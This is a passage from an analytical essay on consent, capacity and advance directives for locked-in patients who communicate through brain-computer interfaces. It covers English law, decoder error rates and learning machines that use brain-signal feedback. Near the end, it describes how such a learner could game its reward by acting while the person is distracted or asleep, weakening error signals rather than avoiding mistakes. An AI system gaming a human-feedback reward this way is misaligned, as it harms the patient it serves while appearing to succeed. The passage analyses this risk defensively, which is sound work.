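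This proposal rightly treats capacity as a matter of degree. A patient who understands most of a decision has a better claim to make it than one who understands none. But an operation either goes ahead or it doesn't. If weaker consent is enough to authorise it, Glannon has lowered the threshold for ordinary consent. If a surrogate must also agree, the patient's answer contributes to a decision that someone else makes. Calling both arrangements "weaker consent" could leave the surgeon unsure whether Victor's no was final.

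### Deciding with other people

Fins, a physician and ethicist, prefers to share the decision openly. His "mosaic" combines the patient's current answers and earlier wishes with the views of the surrogate, a medical professional and a patient advocate. He argues that a surrogate's authority comes from the patient's right of self-determination, which the surrogate exercises while the patient can't. As the patient's abilities return, the surrogate's claim to decide alone should weaken.

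Maggie Worthen could answer questions by moving one eye up or down, but her mother, Nancy, told Fins she would hesitate to let Maggie decide alone because "the only questions that she can answer are the ones I choose". Nancy had also seen Maggie moving and thought she was angry or in pain, when she only wanted to go back to bed. In mosaic decision-making, other people could question an interpretation like that before anyone acted on it.

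In *A Critical Analysis of Joseph Fins' Mosaic Decisionmaking* (2019), Peterson raised three objections to the proposal. He doubted that a mosaic was a suitable metaphor for a process meant to promote the patient's autonomy, considered the proposed legal framework inappropriate, and thought it unclear which patients should take part. The metaphor doesn't account for disagreement, because the stones in a mosaic don't contradict one another. Victor says no, and his sister may say yes. If neither has the authority to decide alone, somebody has to break the tie, and including everybody's view doesn't determine who.

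Istace, a legal scholar, starts from disability law. In supported decision-making, the first question is what help a person needs to make their own decision, rather than whether they pass a test of capacity. That help may come from a device, or from trusted people who explain the options and help interpret the answers. Istace recommends combining the two when doctors first use brain imaging to support decisions.

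The legal basis is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make legally recognised decisions, which differs from the mental abilities doctors assess. The UN committee that monitors the convention concludes that nobody can lose legal capacity because of poor decision-making ability, and that states should abolish all systems in which one person decides for a disabled person. Istace rejects this as unfeasible and potentially harmful. Someone has to decide for a patient in a coma. But he accepts surrogate decisions only as a last resort, when support has failed to produce a meaningful and reliable expression of the patient's will. He also agrees with researchers who think Article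 12 could require states to provide brain imaging to patients who need it to exercise their legal capacity.

This approach would probably help Victor the most. Two noes would start a conversation. His sister, who was there when doctors sedated him after the crash, might suggest asking about the anaesthetic. The doctor could explain it again, offer surgery under a nerve block that would let him stay awake, and ask again a few days later. If he still said no, everyone would at least know more about what he was refusing.

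Supporters can also hinder the patient. Istace describes a suggestion by Peterson and two colleagues that relatives check whether a patient's decoded answers fit his known values. That may catch decoding errors, but it also favours unsurprising answers, as the caretaker's ratings did in the study by Liu and colleagues. If Victor's priorities have changed, his sister is likely to mistake the change for a fault in the decoder. It would be better to use her knowledge to suggest further questions, and to use the known-answer tests to check whether the system works.

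### Assent, dissent and a weak no

The disagreement between these positions is partly about words. A person with capacity who agrees to an operation gives consent, which authorises the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. When a patient without capacity agrees, Fins calls it assent. Assent doesn't authorise anything, so a surrogate must still consent. Saying no is likewise called refusal when the patient has capacity and dissent when they don't.

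The surgeons who operated on the German implant patient had his agreement and written permission from his legal representatives, so they did not have to decide whether his answer counted as consent or assent.

Dissent can deserve more weight than assent. Suppose Victor's decoder were as weak as Ruth's, and his sister thought there was a 20% chance he would object to the operation. One decoded yes would reduce that to about 10%, but little would change because the surgeon would need his sister's consent either way. One decoded no would raise it to 37%. Postponing would then be better if operating against his will would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as delaying needlessly (0.63 ÷ 0.37). When a hand has been curling for three years and a soft pad can protect the palm, waiting another week would do very little harm.

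Medical research rules already give weight to objections from people who can't consent. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, doctors should respect a potential participant's dissent in such cases. In England and Wales, researchers generally may not do anything to which a participant without capacity "appears to object", unless the action is meant to protect them from harm or relieve discomfort. No one has to prove that the objection reflects a considered decision.

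In treatment, the sliding scale can have the opposite effect. If accepting a doctor's recommendation is less risky than rejecting it, a patient needs less capacity to say yes than to say no. *A Critical Analysis of Joseph Fins' Mosaic Decisionmaking* mentions critics who object to this asymmetry. It could mean nobody questions Victor's ability to decide until he disagrees with the surgeon.

Both ideas can be partly right, because delaying surgery to find out more requires less evidence than never operating. A weak no should make the surgeon wait while someone checks the signal and looks for a reason, but it shouldn't rule out treating a treatable infection for good, particularly if the decoder may be stuck on no. A no recorded only because the patient did nothing, as in several of the systems described earlier, isn't dissent, but Victor had to imagine his house to answer no.

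### What the law requires

The main statute in England and Wales is the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies to people aged 16 and over. It presumes that a person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. This standard is far lower than the absolute certainty that Illes wanted, and whoever denies the patient's capacity must meet it.

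Under the Act, a person can't make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. Using and weighing covers much of what doctors elsewhere call appreciation and reasoning. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. Communication may be "by talking, using sign language or any other means", which is broad enough to include a decoded brain signal, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy for the decoding.

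The official code of practice gives blinking an eye and squeezing a hand as examples of adequate communication. It also says that people who are conscious but cannot speak or move at all are unable to communicate, so the Act treats them as unable to decide. If Victor had a reliable decoder, staff could no longer deny his capacity for that reason and would have to consider whether he could understand and weigh the decision. Before concluding that he couldn't, they would have to take all practicable steps to help him. A court might well consider another visit with simpler questions practicable, but it is less clear that it would take the same view of weekly sessions in a scanner two hours away.

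Cabral told the Centre for Brain Health that Canadian law doesn't require speech, even for a request for assisted death. But he knew of no system that could reliably give minimally conscious patients the information they needed and communicate their decisions.

English judges have accepted very limited movements as communication. In *Re AK*, decided before the Act, a 19-year-old man with motor neurone disease could communicate only by moving one eyelid. He used it to say how he wanted to be treated after he lost that movement, and the High Court held that his doctors could lawfully follow his instructions. Tony Nicklinson, paralysed by a stroke, spelled out words by blinking, first with a letter board and later with a computer, while he challenged the law on assisted suicide. But people in the room could see both men move. Neither court had to decide how accurate a decoder must be, or whether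 a patient who could only answer yes or no in a scanner had understood enough.

If Victor has capacity under the Act, his refusal is final, even if the surgeon thinks it unwise. If he lacks capacity, whoever decides must act in his best interests and consider his past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. His sister's opinion is relevant, but she can't legally consent for him without a formal appointment. A serious dispute could go to the Court of Protection.

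In 2015 that court heard the case of a man it called Mr B. He was 73, had a long-standing mental illness and adamantly opposed the amputation of a badly infected foot, though he was likely to die without the operation. The judge found that Mr B lacked capacity to make the decision but, after visiting him in hospital, ruled that amputating against his wishes would not be in his best interests.

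## Refusing life support and changing one's mind

ALS usually kills people by weakening the muscles they breathe with. A mask that pushes air into the lungs helps for a while. When it is no longer enough, the patient either dies or has a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe through which a ventilator can breathe for them.

A ventilator doesn't slow ALS. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* (Vansteensel, Klein and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of patients who had spent more than five years on one. About 18% had lost all voluntary movement, and another third could barely communicate. A person with ALS who accepts a ventilator therefore risks losing the ability to ask for it to be turned off.

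How much choice patients have depends on where they live. For *‘An Unimaginable Challenge’*, Ozeki-Hayashi and Wilkinson (2025) interviewed 16 doctors in Japan, the UK and the US. British doctors said the treatment was largely unavailable, and most would not bring it up unless the patient did. Far more patients have it in Japan, where public insurance pays for it, but doctors there fear prosecution if they later stop it. One asks patients to confirm beforehand that they understand they can never stop, "even if they really want to".

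Many patients never choose whether to go on a ventilator. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) found that 12 of 17 ventilated patients in Poland had been put on the ventilator in an emergency, seven of them without any earlier information about it. *Coping and end-of-life decision-making in ALS* (Spoden, Wenzel and colleagues, 2024) describes a man called Chris who had refused to think about his future, so his wife chose the mask for him and, a year later, the ventilator. He told the interviewers, "I am very grateful to my wife for deciding instead of me."

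Other patients decide very early. Eickhoff, Schöne-Seifert and colleagues (2024), in *Perspektiven auf das Lebensende*, surveyed 328 Germans with ALS, of whom 235 had an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer say so. Of these directives, 52% refused a ventilator outright, and 46% named irreversible loss of communication as a reason to stop life-prolonging treatment. Only 3% of the people surveyed were on a ventilator, so nearly all were predicting how they would feel about living on one. More than half of those with a directive had written it without a doctor's advice. Blanket refusals of life-prolonging treatment were rarer among people who had been ill for longer, perhaps because people become more willing to accept treatment over time or because those who refuse it die sooner.

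### Asking and acting

Poppe and Elger quote the researcher Andrea Kübler recalling a locked-in man with ALS who still enjoyed life but wanted assisted suicide before he lost all movement. They ask whether a brain-computer interface could let patients like him wait.

Most countries allow patients to have a ventilator withdrawn, and a patient only has to communicate that they want this. Assisted suicide is legal in far fewer places and often requires the person to take the final step themselves. In Switzerland, a small movement of a finger, toe or jaw can be enough, but completely locked-in patients cannot move at all. Poppe and Elger argue that some of these patients should be able to take the final step through a brain-computer interface, provided they have decision-making capacity, and that the law should treat this like a movement. They reason that people who harm others through an interface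 are legally responsible for it, so the same control should count when the act affects only the user.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a court can blame someone for carelessly leaving a device on without finding that they meant everything it did. A court also has time to examine a single event after it happens, whereas here someone would have to be sure beforehand. Poppe and Elger mention another solution, which is to let a doctor act for a patient who is physically unable to, as the Australian state of Victoria does. The interface would then only have to convey the patient's request, as it would for a ventilator.

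Their argument about preparation is stronger. ALS progresses over years, so a patient can learn to use an interface while still able to communicate by eye movement, and staff can compare the answers from the two methods. They can check even answers about preferences this way. If a woman answers with her eyes that she would rather stay at home than go to hospital, the interface should give the same answer.

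A decoder that matches a patient's eye-signalled answers now may become unreliable later. Scalp electrodes pick up eye movements as well as brain activity, so a decoder trained on someone who glances upwards for yes might learn the glance and fail when the patient can no longer make it. The patient's brain signals may also change as the disease advances. Staff would have to keep testing the decoder on questions with known answers after the patient lost eye movement.

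Poppe and Elger suggest that some patients might live longer if they had a dependable way to stop life support later. Kübler's patient might have waited if he had trusted an interface to pass on his wish to stop. Poppe and Elger admit this is speculation, but it is plausible, and it would give even patients who want to live a reason to care how reliable these devices are.

### When everyone expects a yes

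Their most debatable suggestion is that a lower standard of communication could be acceptable when a patient would only be repeating a very stable earlier wish.

Bayes' rule partly supports requiring less evidence when a patient's answer matches her long-held wishes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a patient who has always wanted her ventilator stopped at this stage still does. If a decoder is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, three yeses in a row raise that chance to 99%. If the chance started at 50%, it would take six.

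But an expected answer is poor evidence that the decoder works. Suppose that of 100 such patients, 90 still want to stop and ten have changed their minds, and staff ask each of them once.

| Decoder | Answers of "stop" | Share that are correct | Changed minds it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 66 | 95% | 3 of 10 |
| Random | 50 | 90% | 5 of 10 |
| Stuck on "stop" | 100 | 90% | 10 of 10 |

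The stuck decoder uses no information from anyone's brain, yet nine in ten of its answers are correct and all of them match what the family expected. Families would probably take this as proof that it works. But it would be wrong about all ten people for whom asking made a difference, because their wishes were not what their families expected.

If the patient's earlier wish is enough to justify stopping the ventilator, staff can act on it without a decoder. If they ask because she may have changed her mind, the decoder must be able to detect that she has. A stable wish can reduce how often staff need to repeat the question, but the decoder must still pass the usual tests. Poppe and Elger also raise the possibility of a directive that sets out the procedure instead of the outcome. A patient could specify in advance how accurate the decoder must be, how often staff should ask, and what they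 should do if the answers conflict. This seems the better idea because she would choose which mistake she would rather risk.

### Who answers the surveys

The 90% was an assumption, and nobody has measured how often completely locked-in patients change their minds. Surveys of people who are locked in but can still communicate offer some guidance.

Life with locked-in syndrome looks unbearable to many people who don't have it. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end of life issues* questioned 3,332 people at conferences, about half of them clinicians. Three-quarters opposed withdrawing treatment from locked-in patients, but 56% would not want to be kept alive in that condition themselves.

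In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patient association who had locked-in syndrome, mostly caused by strokes. They asked people to rate their lives from −5 (as bad as the worst period they could remember) to +5 (as good as the best period before they became locked in). Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 scored zero or more, which counted as happy. The other 18 had a median score of −4. Only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it, although 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

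Of the 168 people invited, 91 replied (54%), and 26 of those left out answers the study needed. Those 26 were in more pain and had less education than the other respondents. The share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 people without usable answers were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Helpers assisted with the questionnaire, which may have discouraged complaints, and more than half of the 65 people who gave usable answers had recovered some speech. Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made people look happier than they were.

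People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier, but this may be because the unhappy ones died sooner. Following the same people over time helps with this problem. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, contacted 197 people in 2007, got 67 replies, and heard from 39 of them again six years later. Thirty rated their lives both times, and 21 of them gave the same score or a higher one the second time.

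For ALS the samples are even smaller. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues contacted the carers of 103 locked-in patients and interviewed 19 patients. All 17 on a ventilator would choose ventilation again, though eight of the 19 rated their lives below zero on the scale the French surveys used. Polish law gives patients no way to stop a ventilator, so some may have accepted something they couldn't change. In Germany, Aust, Linse and colleagues found that nine of 11 ventilated patients would choose ventilation again and two would not (*Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state*, 2022).

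Researchers often report that relatives underestimate how well these patients feel, and Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) draw the same conclusion from earlier studies in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*. The evidence from ALS is less clear. Carers in the Polish study overestimated patients' depression, but they underrated quality of life by an amount that could easily have been due to chance. Aust and colleagues compared 15 patients with their partners and found no reliable difference overall. On one scale, partners rated eight patients' lives too low and six too high. The underrated patients were those who rated their own lives highly, as one would expect if partners were guessing near the average.

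Partners who felt more burdened by caring also gave lower ratings on that scale. Exhaustion may have made their view more negative, or caring for someone who seems miserable may be more exhausting. Either way, a surrogate's confidence that "she can't want to live like this" deserves some questioning.

Everyone in these surveys could still communicate, usually with their eyes. In the French follow-up, people who relied on a yes-or-no code rated their lives lower than those who didn't, but this link was no longer reliable once Rousseau and colleagues accounted for suicidal thoughts. A completely locked-in patient with a yes-or-no decoder would be worse off than either group.

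### What adaptation changes

One explanation for the high scores is response shift, the kind of change that might have led Victor to refuse an operation he would once have accepted. Rousseau and colleagues divide it into three processes. In reconceptualisation, people change what they mean by a good life. In reprioritisation, they give more weight to some parts of life, such as family, and less to others, such as work. In recalibration, they change their internal standard, so that a day without choking, once unremarkable, now counts as a good day.

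Recalibration makes the surveys harder to interpret, because a score can rise from 0 to 3 without the person feeling any better. The other two processes can change what someone wants, which matters more for an advance directive.

In *Stable value sets, psychological well-being, and the disability paradox*, L. Syd M Johnson points out that non-disabled people tend to presume that severe disability makes life hardly worth living, and that this presumption can shape advance directives and surrogates' decisions. If the person later adapts, their directive may record a fear they no longer have. Johnson argues that a patient's present preference should not be dismissed as untrue just because it differs from the old one.

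One of the patients described in *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS* (Bublitz, Becker and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly changed his limit for accepting life support. He was 44, had a young daughter, and at first said he would reconsider life support if his eye-tracking computer stopped working for him. As his control of it became unreliable, he proposed a six-month trial of living in a nearly locked-in state. Then he caught pneumonia and used his remaining sideways eye movements to ask for intensive care.

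But no one can safely predict that a particular patient will adapt. More than a quarter of the people in the first French survey were unhappy, some after many years. Some people also stop wanting treatment they once wanted. Of the 23 people in the follow-up who had wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still wanted it in 2013.

Bruno and colleagues propose a moratorium on newly locked-in patients' requests to die until the patients' well-being has settled, which may take a year. This makes sense after a stroke, because the patient will usually still be able to ask a year later, but a patient with late ALS may no longer be able to ask by then.

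### A directive against a decoder

Irene has ALS. While she could still type with her eyes, she wrote a directive telling doctors to stop her ventilator once she had irreversibly lost the ability to communicate, and she repeated this to her husband for two years. Her eyes stopped responding five months ago. Now an interface that is right 70% of the time on known-answer questions reports that she wants to go on living.

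The directive may not apply. If the decoder works, Irene can still communicate, so her condition has not been met. If it doesn't, the condition has been met, but her reported wish to live is noise. Her reason for setting the condition also matters. A working interface removes much of that reason if she dreaded being unable to talk to her husband, but none of it if she dreaded lying motionless for years. A directive that refused a ventilator in all circumstances, as half of those in the German survey did, would conflict directly with the decoded answer.

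There are strong reasons to follow the directive. Irene wrote it when nobody doubted what she meant or whether she could decide, and she had years to take it back. The people around her may also be too ready to see signs that she wants to live. Bublitz and colleagues describe a woman with a very similar directive whose eye signals had become too inconsistent to interpret. Her family and the palliative team agreed not to treat future infections with antibiotics, but some of her nurses saw a "will to live" in the flickering of her eyes. She lived for another 15 months. If doubtful signals could easily override directives, patients would have less reason to trust that their directives would be followed, and more might choose to die early, as Kübler's patient planned to.

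The decoded answer also deserves weight, because the directive was a prediction about a life Irene had not experienced and is now living. If staff refuse to consider the answer, she has no way to revoke the directive, even if she has changed her mind.

Staff would find it hard to settle the matter by judging whether Irene's life is good for her. *Domains of Well-Being in Minimally Conscious Patients* (Graham, 2018) explains much the same difficulty in judging this for people who can barely communicate.

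Her husband thinks there is a 20% chance that she now wants to live. As in Victor's case, one decoded answer raises it to 37%, and five matching answers on separate days would raise it to 95% if the errors were independent. A single answer is too weak to cancel the directive, but it is a good reason to wait, because staff can stop life support later but can't reverse her death. At 37%, waiting two weeks is the better choice unless two unwanted weeks on a ventilator are more than about 60% as bad as ending a life she wants to keep.

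Taken alone, this reasoning would justify waiting forever. After two weeks it would justify two more, even if the chance that she wanted to live had fallen to 5%, so no directive would ever take effect. Continuing by mistake is also only partly reversible. Staff can turn the ventilator off later, but they can't give back months that she may have spent in pain. In a country where they can't turn the ventilator off later, the mistake isn't reversible at all.

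The delay therefore needs a purpose and an end date. Staff could take a month to test the decoder on questions whose answers they already know and to ask about the ventilator on different days, alternating between "Do you want to go on?" and "Do you want to stop?" If the decoder passes and Irene keeps choosing life, they should continue the ventilator, even if they can't fully assess her capacity. If its accuracy falls to chance, its output is no longer evidence that she wants to live, and staff should follow the directive. If the results are still mixed after a month, no calculation will settle the matter. It would help to know what Irene thought should happen in this situation, which her doctors could have asked her while she could still type.

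The opposite conflict calls for much stronger evidence. Vansteensel and colleagues warn that an interface could wrongly report a wish to withdraw treatment or to die. If Irene's directive had asked for the ventilator to continue, and her husband thought there was only a 5% chance that she now wanted to stop, five decoded requests to stop would raise that chance to 78%. If staff acted on them, there would be a more than one-in-five risk of ending her life against her wishes. Reaching 99% would take nine requests in a row. Even if she did want to stop, this decoder would produce such a run only 4% of the time, so staff would have to consider whether the decoder was stuck.

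## Could an AI system act on these signals?

In the cases so far, a nurse, doctor or relative decided how to respond to a decoded signal. Engineers are now building machines that act on such signals directly.

Suppose Ruth's nursing home attaches a robot arm to her bed. The arm could carry out a deliberate command by lifting her cup whenever she imagines moving her right hand. It could respond to a passive signal by shifting her pillow when her heart rate jumps. Or it could learn her preferences without asking her, by recording how her brain reacts to everything it does and gradually changing its behavior.

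A falsely detected command might make the arm spill one cup. A mistaken adjustment lasts until somebody notices it. If the arm learns something wrong, it could repeat the mistake every day, and staff would struggle to trace the cause because the error would have built up over hundreds of small reactions.

### Knowing when there is no command

A system that acts on a person's commands must also detect when there is no command. Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCommitSSM*, recorded EEG, arm-muscle activity and eye movements from 32 adults doing everyday tasks, such as picking up a bottle or switching on a fan. Their system estimates how ready the person is to act. It starts a robot arm only if that estimate stays high for a while, a camera detects the object, and the arm can reach it without hitting anything.

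With all its sensors working, the system issued 0.75 false commands per 1,000 two-second stretches of rest. The stretches overlapped, each starting a quarter second after the last, so 1,000 of them cover only about four minutes. At that rate, a person resting for an hour would trigger about 11 false commands, though the camera and reach checks would block some of them.

The participants could also move their own arms. With EEG alone, the system's accuracy at telling action from rest fell from 95% to 79%, and even that figure came from people who were actually moving. The researchers tested the robot arm by replaying recordings, so nobody was controlling it live.

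### The brain's response to a mistake

Most machines that adjust to brain activity or learn from it use the error-related potential, an EEG pattern that appears when someone notices a mistake. The voltage over the front and middle of the scalp usually dips about 80 milliseconds after a person makes an error, and a larger rise follows at 200 to 500 milliseconds (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026, *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*). A similar response occurs when people watch a machine go wrong. Both responses are involuntary, so the person doesn't have to learn a code or make an effort to answer.

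The response indicates that something was wrong but doesn't identify what the person wanted instead. Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* that this is enough when there are only two options, because rejecting one leaves the other. With more options, the answer is still unclear. If Ruth's brain responds this way when the arm offers tea, she might want water, juice or a straw, or she might want to be left alone.

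Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used the error response in work with robots, all in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87.2%. In one study, a simulated wheelchair planned a new route whenever it detected an error response as it approached an obstacle, and detection was 78.6% accurate. If that figure held for both good and bad moves, and one move in 20 bothered the user, about five out of six detected errors would be false alarms. That would be acceptable if the chair only recalculated its route, but not if it braked hard each time.

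Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to pictures in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*. Ten healthy people looked at computer-generated images and pressed a button to show whether they were satisfied. A decoder learned to predict their answer from the EEG just before the press and was right 80.7% of the time. The researchers had discarded images that a person rated inconsistently, so the decoder was tested only on fairly clear opinions. In use, when the decoder detected dissatisfaction, an AI model rewrote the image request and produced another picture. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92%.

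The study compared later images only with the first one, so it's unclear how much the brain signal contributed. If every new image had the same 65% chance of pleasing the viewer, a decoder this accurate could raise the share of pleasing images to about 88% just by rejecting bad ones. But rewriting the request might also have improved the images without any EEG. A control condition that redrew images while ignoring the EEG would have separated the two effects. Since the decoder detects only dissatisfaction, the AI model has to infer what the viewer disliked.

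### Teaching a robot by disapproving

The wheelchair and the image system respond to a signal without changing how they behave afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions and adjusts its future behaviour according to a reward, a number that is higher when an action turns out well. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) used the error response to set this reward.

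Twelve able-bodied volunteers watched a cursor, then a simulated robot arm, then a real one, move step by step among nine or 13 positions. The volunteers knew which position was the target, but the machine did not. To train the detector, each of them first watched about 350 moves, of which 20% went the wrong way. After that the machine started moving at random. Following each move, it received a reward of −1 if the detector found an error response and +1 if it didn't, and updated the value it had assigned to that move:

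new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.4 × value of the best next move − old value)

All values started at zero, so if the first move produced an error response, its value dropped to −0.1. The machine increasingly chose the moves with the highest values but still tried others occasionally.

The detector was right only 72.5 to 74.3% of the time, depending on the experiment. That was enough because its mistakes tended to average out. At 74% accuracy, a good move earns +1 in 74% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of +0.48, while a bad move averages −0.48. Over 100 moves, the machines reached the target about 12 times, compared with just over two for random movement. The robot arms also learned to reach targets that the detector had not been trained on, which suggests it was not simply recognising a direction of movement.

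This is good evidence that a machine can learn from involuntary brain responses. But the experimenters chose the targets, so the machines learned what the volunteers were told to treat as correct, which may differ from what the volunteers would have liked.

### Later learners, and whose opinion they learn

Recent work uses harder tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a simulated arm had to pick up a can and move it without hitting nearby objects. Kim's decoder estimated the probability of an error response, and the reward was 1 minus that probability. The arm also received rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time. An arm trained without the brain signal almost never succeeded, and one trained with a detailed hand-designed reward succeeded 54% of the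 time. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports faster learning, on an arm with seven joints.

Kim's decoder was right 70 to 90% of the time for most of the 12 people whose EEG it used. However, the EEG came from an existing dataset, recorded while they watched a different robot. Kim hoped the arm in the experiment would learn how much space people like it to leave around obstacles, but none of the 12 had seen its route, so their EEG can't reflect what they thought of it. The experiment shows that a reward this noisy can still train a robot, but not that the robot learned anyone's preference.

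*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used near-infrared recordings from 21 people who had watched or steered a simulated robot. A decoder sorted the robot's actions into good and bad with a score of 0.67 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Using the decoder's output to adjust the values of actions made the robot learn faster, but using it to adjust the reward hardly helped. The gain shrank when the researchers deliberately corrupted the output, which is good evidence that the gain came from the brain recordings.

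However, a near-optimal computer program labelled the actions as good or bad, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have disagreed with its labels. If someone preferred a slow, careful movement that the program labelled bad, the decoder would be trained to treat their approval as disapproval. *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026) avoids part of this problem by labelling an error only when the participant pressed a button to report one. A patient who can't press a button could provide the labels by deliberately answering yes or no.

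The largest reported gain came from a system that needs no brain recordings once it is trained. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Zhuang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people drove in a simulator behind a car that braked without warning. The sudden braking produced a P300 brain response. A neural network learned to predict from the view of the road whether this response would be strong, and was right 82% of the time. The researchers then trained a self-driving program, deducting points whenever the network predicted a strong response.

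In the braking test, this program scored 79 out of 100, compared with 16 for a standard learner and 66 for one trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Its lead over the choice-trained program could easily be luck, because each method had only five training runs and the scores varied by 30 points or more. The improvement over the standard learner is more convincing. However, the program learned to avoid scenes that startle drivers or demand effort from them. That is usually wise on the road, but a machine in a nursing home that avoided everything startling might never suggest a trip to the garden.

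### Surprise is not disapproval

The same problem may affect the error response. Mistakes are usually rare in these experiments, and therefore surprising, so it's hard to tell whether the brain is responding to the mistake or to the surprise.

Albrecht and Bellebaum (2020), in *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions*, describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory that separated whether an action was wrong from whether it was unexpected. Participants watched a player guess which of two shells hid a ball. In some rounds they saw someone swap the ball without the player noticing, so they expected a wrong guess. Their brains then responded more strongly when the player pointed to the correct shell. Surprise would explain this, but so would empathy, because the player believed the ball was under the other shell and so had made a slip from their own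 point of view. *Slip or fallacy?*, a later paper on pianists' errors, reports that further studies from the laboratory favour the surprise explanation.

A related response follows feedback about wins and losses. In *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, this response was stronger when people avoided a loss than when they suffered one, even though avoiding a loss is better. *Response-based outcome predictions and confidence regulate feedback processing and learning* presents the more common view that the response is stronger the further an outcome falls short of what the person expected.

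Iturrate's experiment offers some support for the common view. The machines moved at random at first, so wrong moves were common and should not have been very surprising, yet the detector worked as well then as it did later. But volunteers who knew the target may have kept expecting sensible moves and been surprised by wrong ones.

Until researchers settle this, a cautious designer should assume that a pleasant surprise can set off the detector too. Suppose Ruth's arm brings tea instead of her usual water. The detector registers an error 74% of the time if she dislikes the change, and 60% of the time if she is pleased but startled. If the two reactions were equally likely beforehand, a detected error raises the chance that she dislikes the change from 50% to only 55%. A learning system that treated each detection as disapproval could stop bringing tea before she got used to it.

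### Fewer responses instead of fewer mistakes

A machine rewarded when a person shows no error response can increase its reward by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that produce weaker responses. The learning rule reinforces both in the same way.

Achanccaray and colleagues report that boredom and mental workload both weaken the error response. If Ruth's arm could choose when to act, it might learn to do unwelcome things while the television was on. It might also learn to move so gradually that her brain had no clear moment to react to, since Iturrate's detector analyzed only the period from 200 to 800 milliseconds after a movement began. While Ruth slept, no action would produce an error response, and the machine would record that as approval. The machine could learn these behaviors without understanding her or intending to deceive her, because actions that happened to earn more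 reward would become more common.

The robot in Iturrate's experiment could only move one step at a time, so it had little chance to do this. Zhuang's driving program had more opportunity, because a parked car produces very few frightening scenes. The researchers blocked that shortcut by penalising standing still and crashing. A designer can anticipate parking fairly easily, but a machine that controls a patient's lights, music and meals could find shortcuts that nobody thought to penalise.

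Rewarding a machine when a person shows signs of attraction has a similar flaw. A machine that learned from the EEG responses to vaping products described earlier might keep offering those products to someone who was trying to quit.

One protection would be to test the detector while the machine is learning. The arm could occasionally make a deliberate, harmless mistake, such as reaching towards an empty table. If the detector missed several of these, the machine would stop counting silence as approval. Staff could also ask Ruth directly, through her yes-or-no decoder, whether she likes what the arm has started doing. The arm should not earn reward from her answers, or it might learn to influence those as well.

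### When to act, ask or call someone

A machine that estimates what Ruth wants still needs a rule for when to act on the estimate. Let p be the probability that she wants the action, C the cost of acting if she doesn't, and D the cost of holding back if she does. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and holding back has an expected cost of p × D. Acting is better when its expected cost is lower, which happens when

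p > C ÷ (C + D)

For moving a pillow, C and D are about equal, so the machine should act when p is above 50%. If Ruth was equally likely to want the pillow moved or left alone, one yes from her 70% decoder raises p to 70%, which is enough.

If an action is irreversible and acting wrongly would be 99 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold rises to 99%. Each no cancels one yes, so only the difference between their numbers matters. Starting from even odds, a lead of five yeses gives a probability of 98.6%, and a lead of six gives 99.4%. The machine therefore needs six more yeses than noes, if the errors are independent.

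Reaching a lead of six in either direction would take about 15 questions on average, or an hour and a quarter at the tennis-and-house scanner's five minutes per question. Waiting for a lead is much safer than waiting for a first yes. If Ruth didn't want the action, her decoder would reach a lead of six in favour only about once in 160 attempts, however long the questions went on. But if in one session out of ten the decoder read yes every time, whatever she wanted, the probability that she wanted the action would be only 67% after six yeses in a row.

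The machine can also ask again before acting. After one yes about the pillow, one more question can't improve the decision, because a no would only return the odds to even. Two more questions would reduce the chance of a mistake from 30% to about 22%, which is worthwhile if answering both bothers Ruth less than about 8% as much as a misplaced pillow would. Otherwise the arm may as well move the pillow and ask whether that's better.

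Calling a nurse makes sense when the call would do less harm than the expected harm of either acting or holding back. The table is based on the assumptions that a call does a fifth as much harm as wrongly holding back, and that the nurse then makes the right decision.

| | Moving a pillow (C = D) | Irreversible act (C = 99 × D) |
|---|---|---|
| Act, if nobody can be called | above 50% | above 99% |
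| Act without calling | above 80% | above 99.8% |
| Call a nurse | 20 to 80% | 20 to 99.8% |
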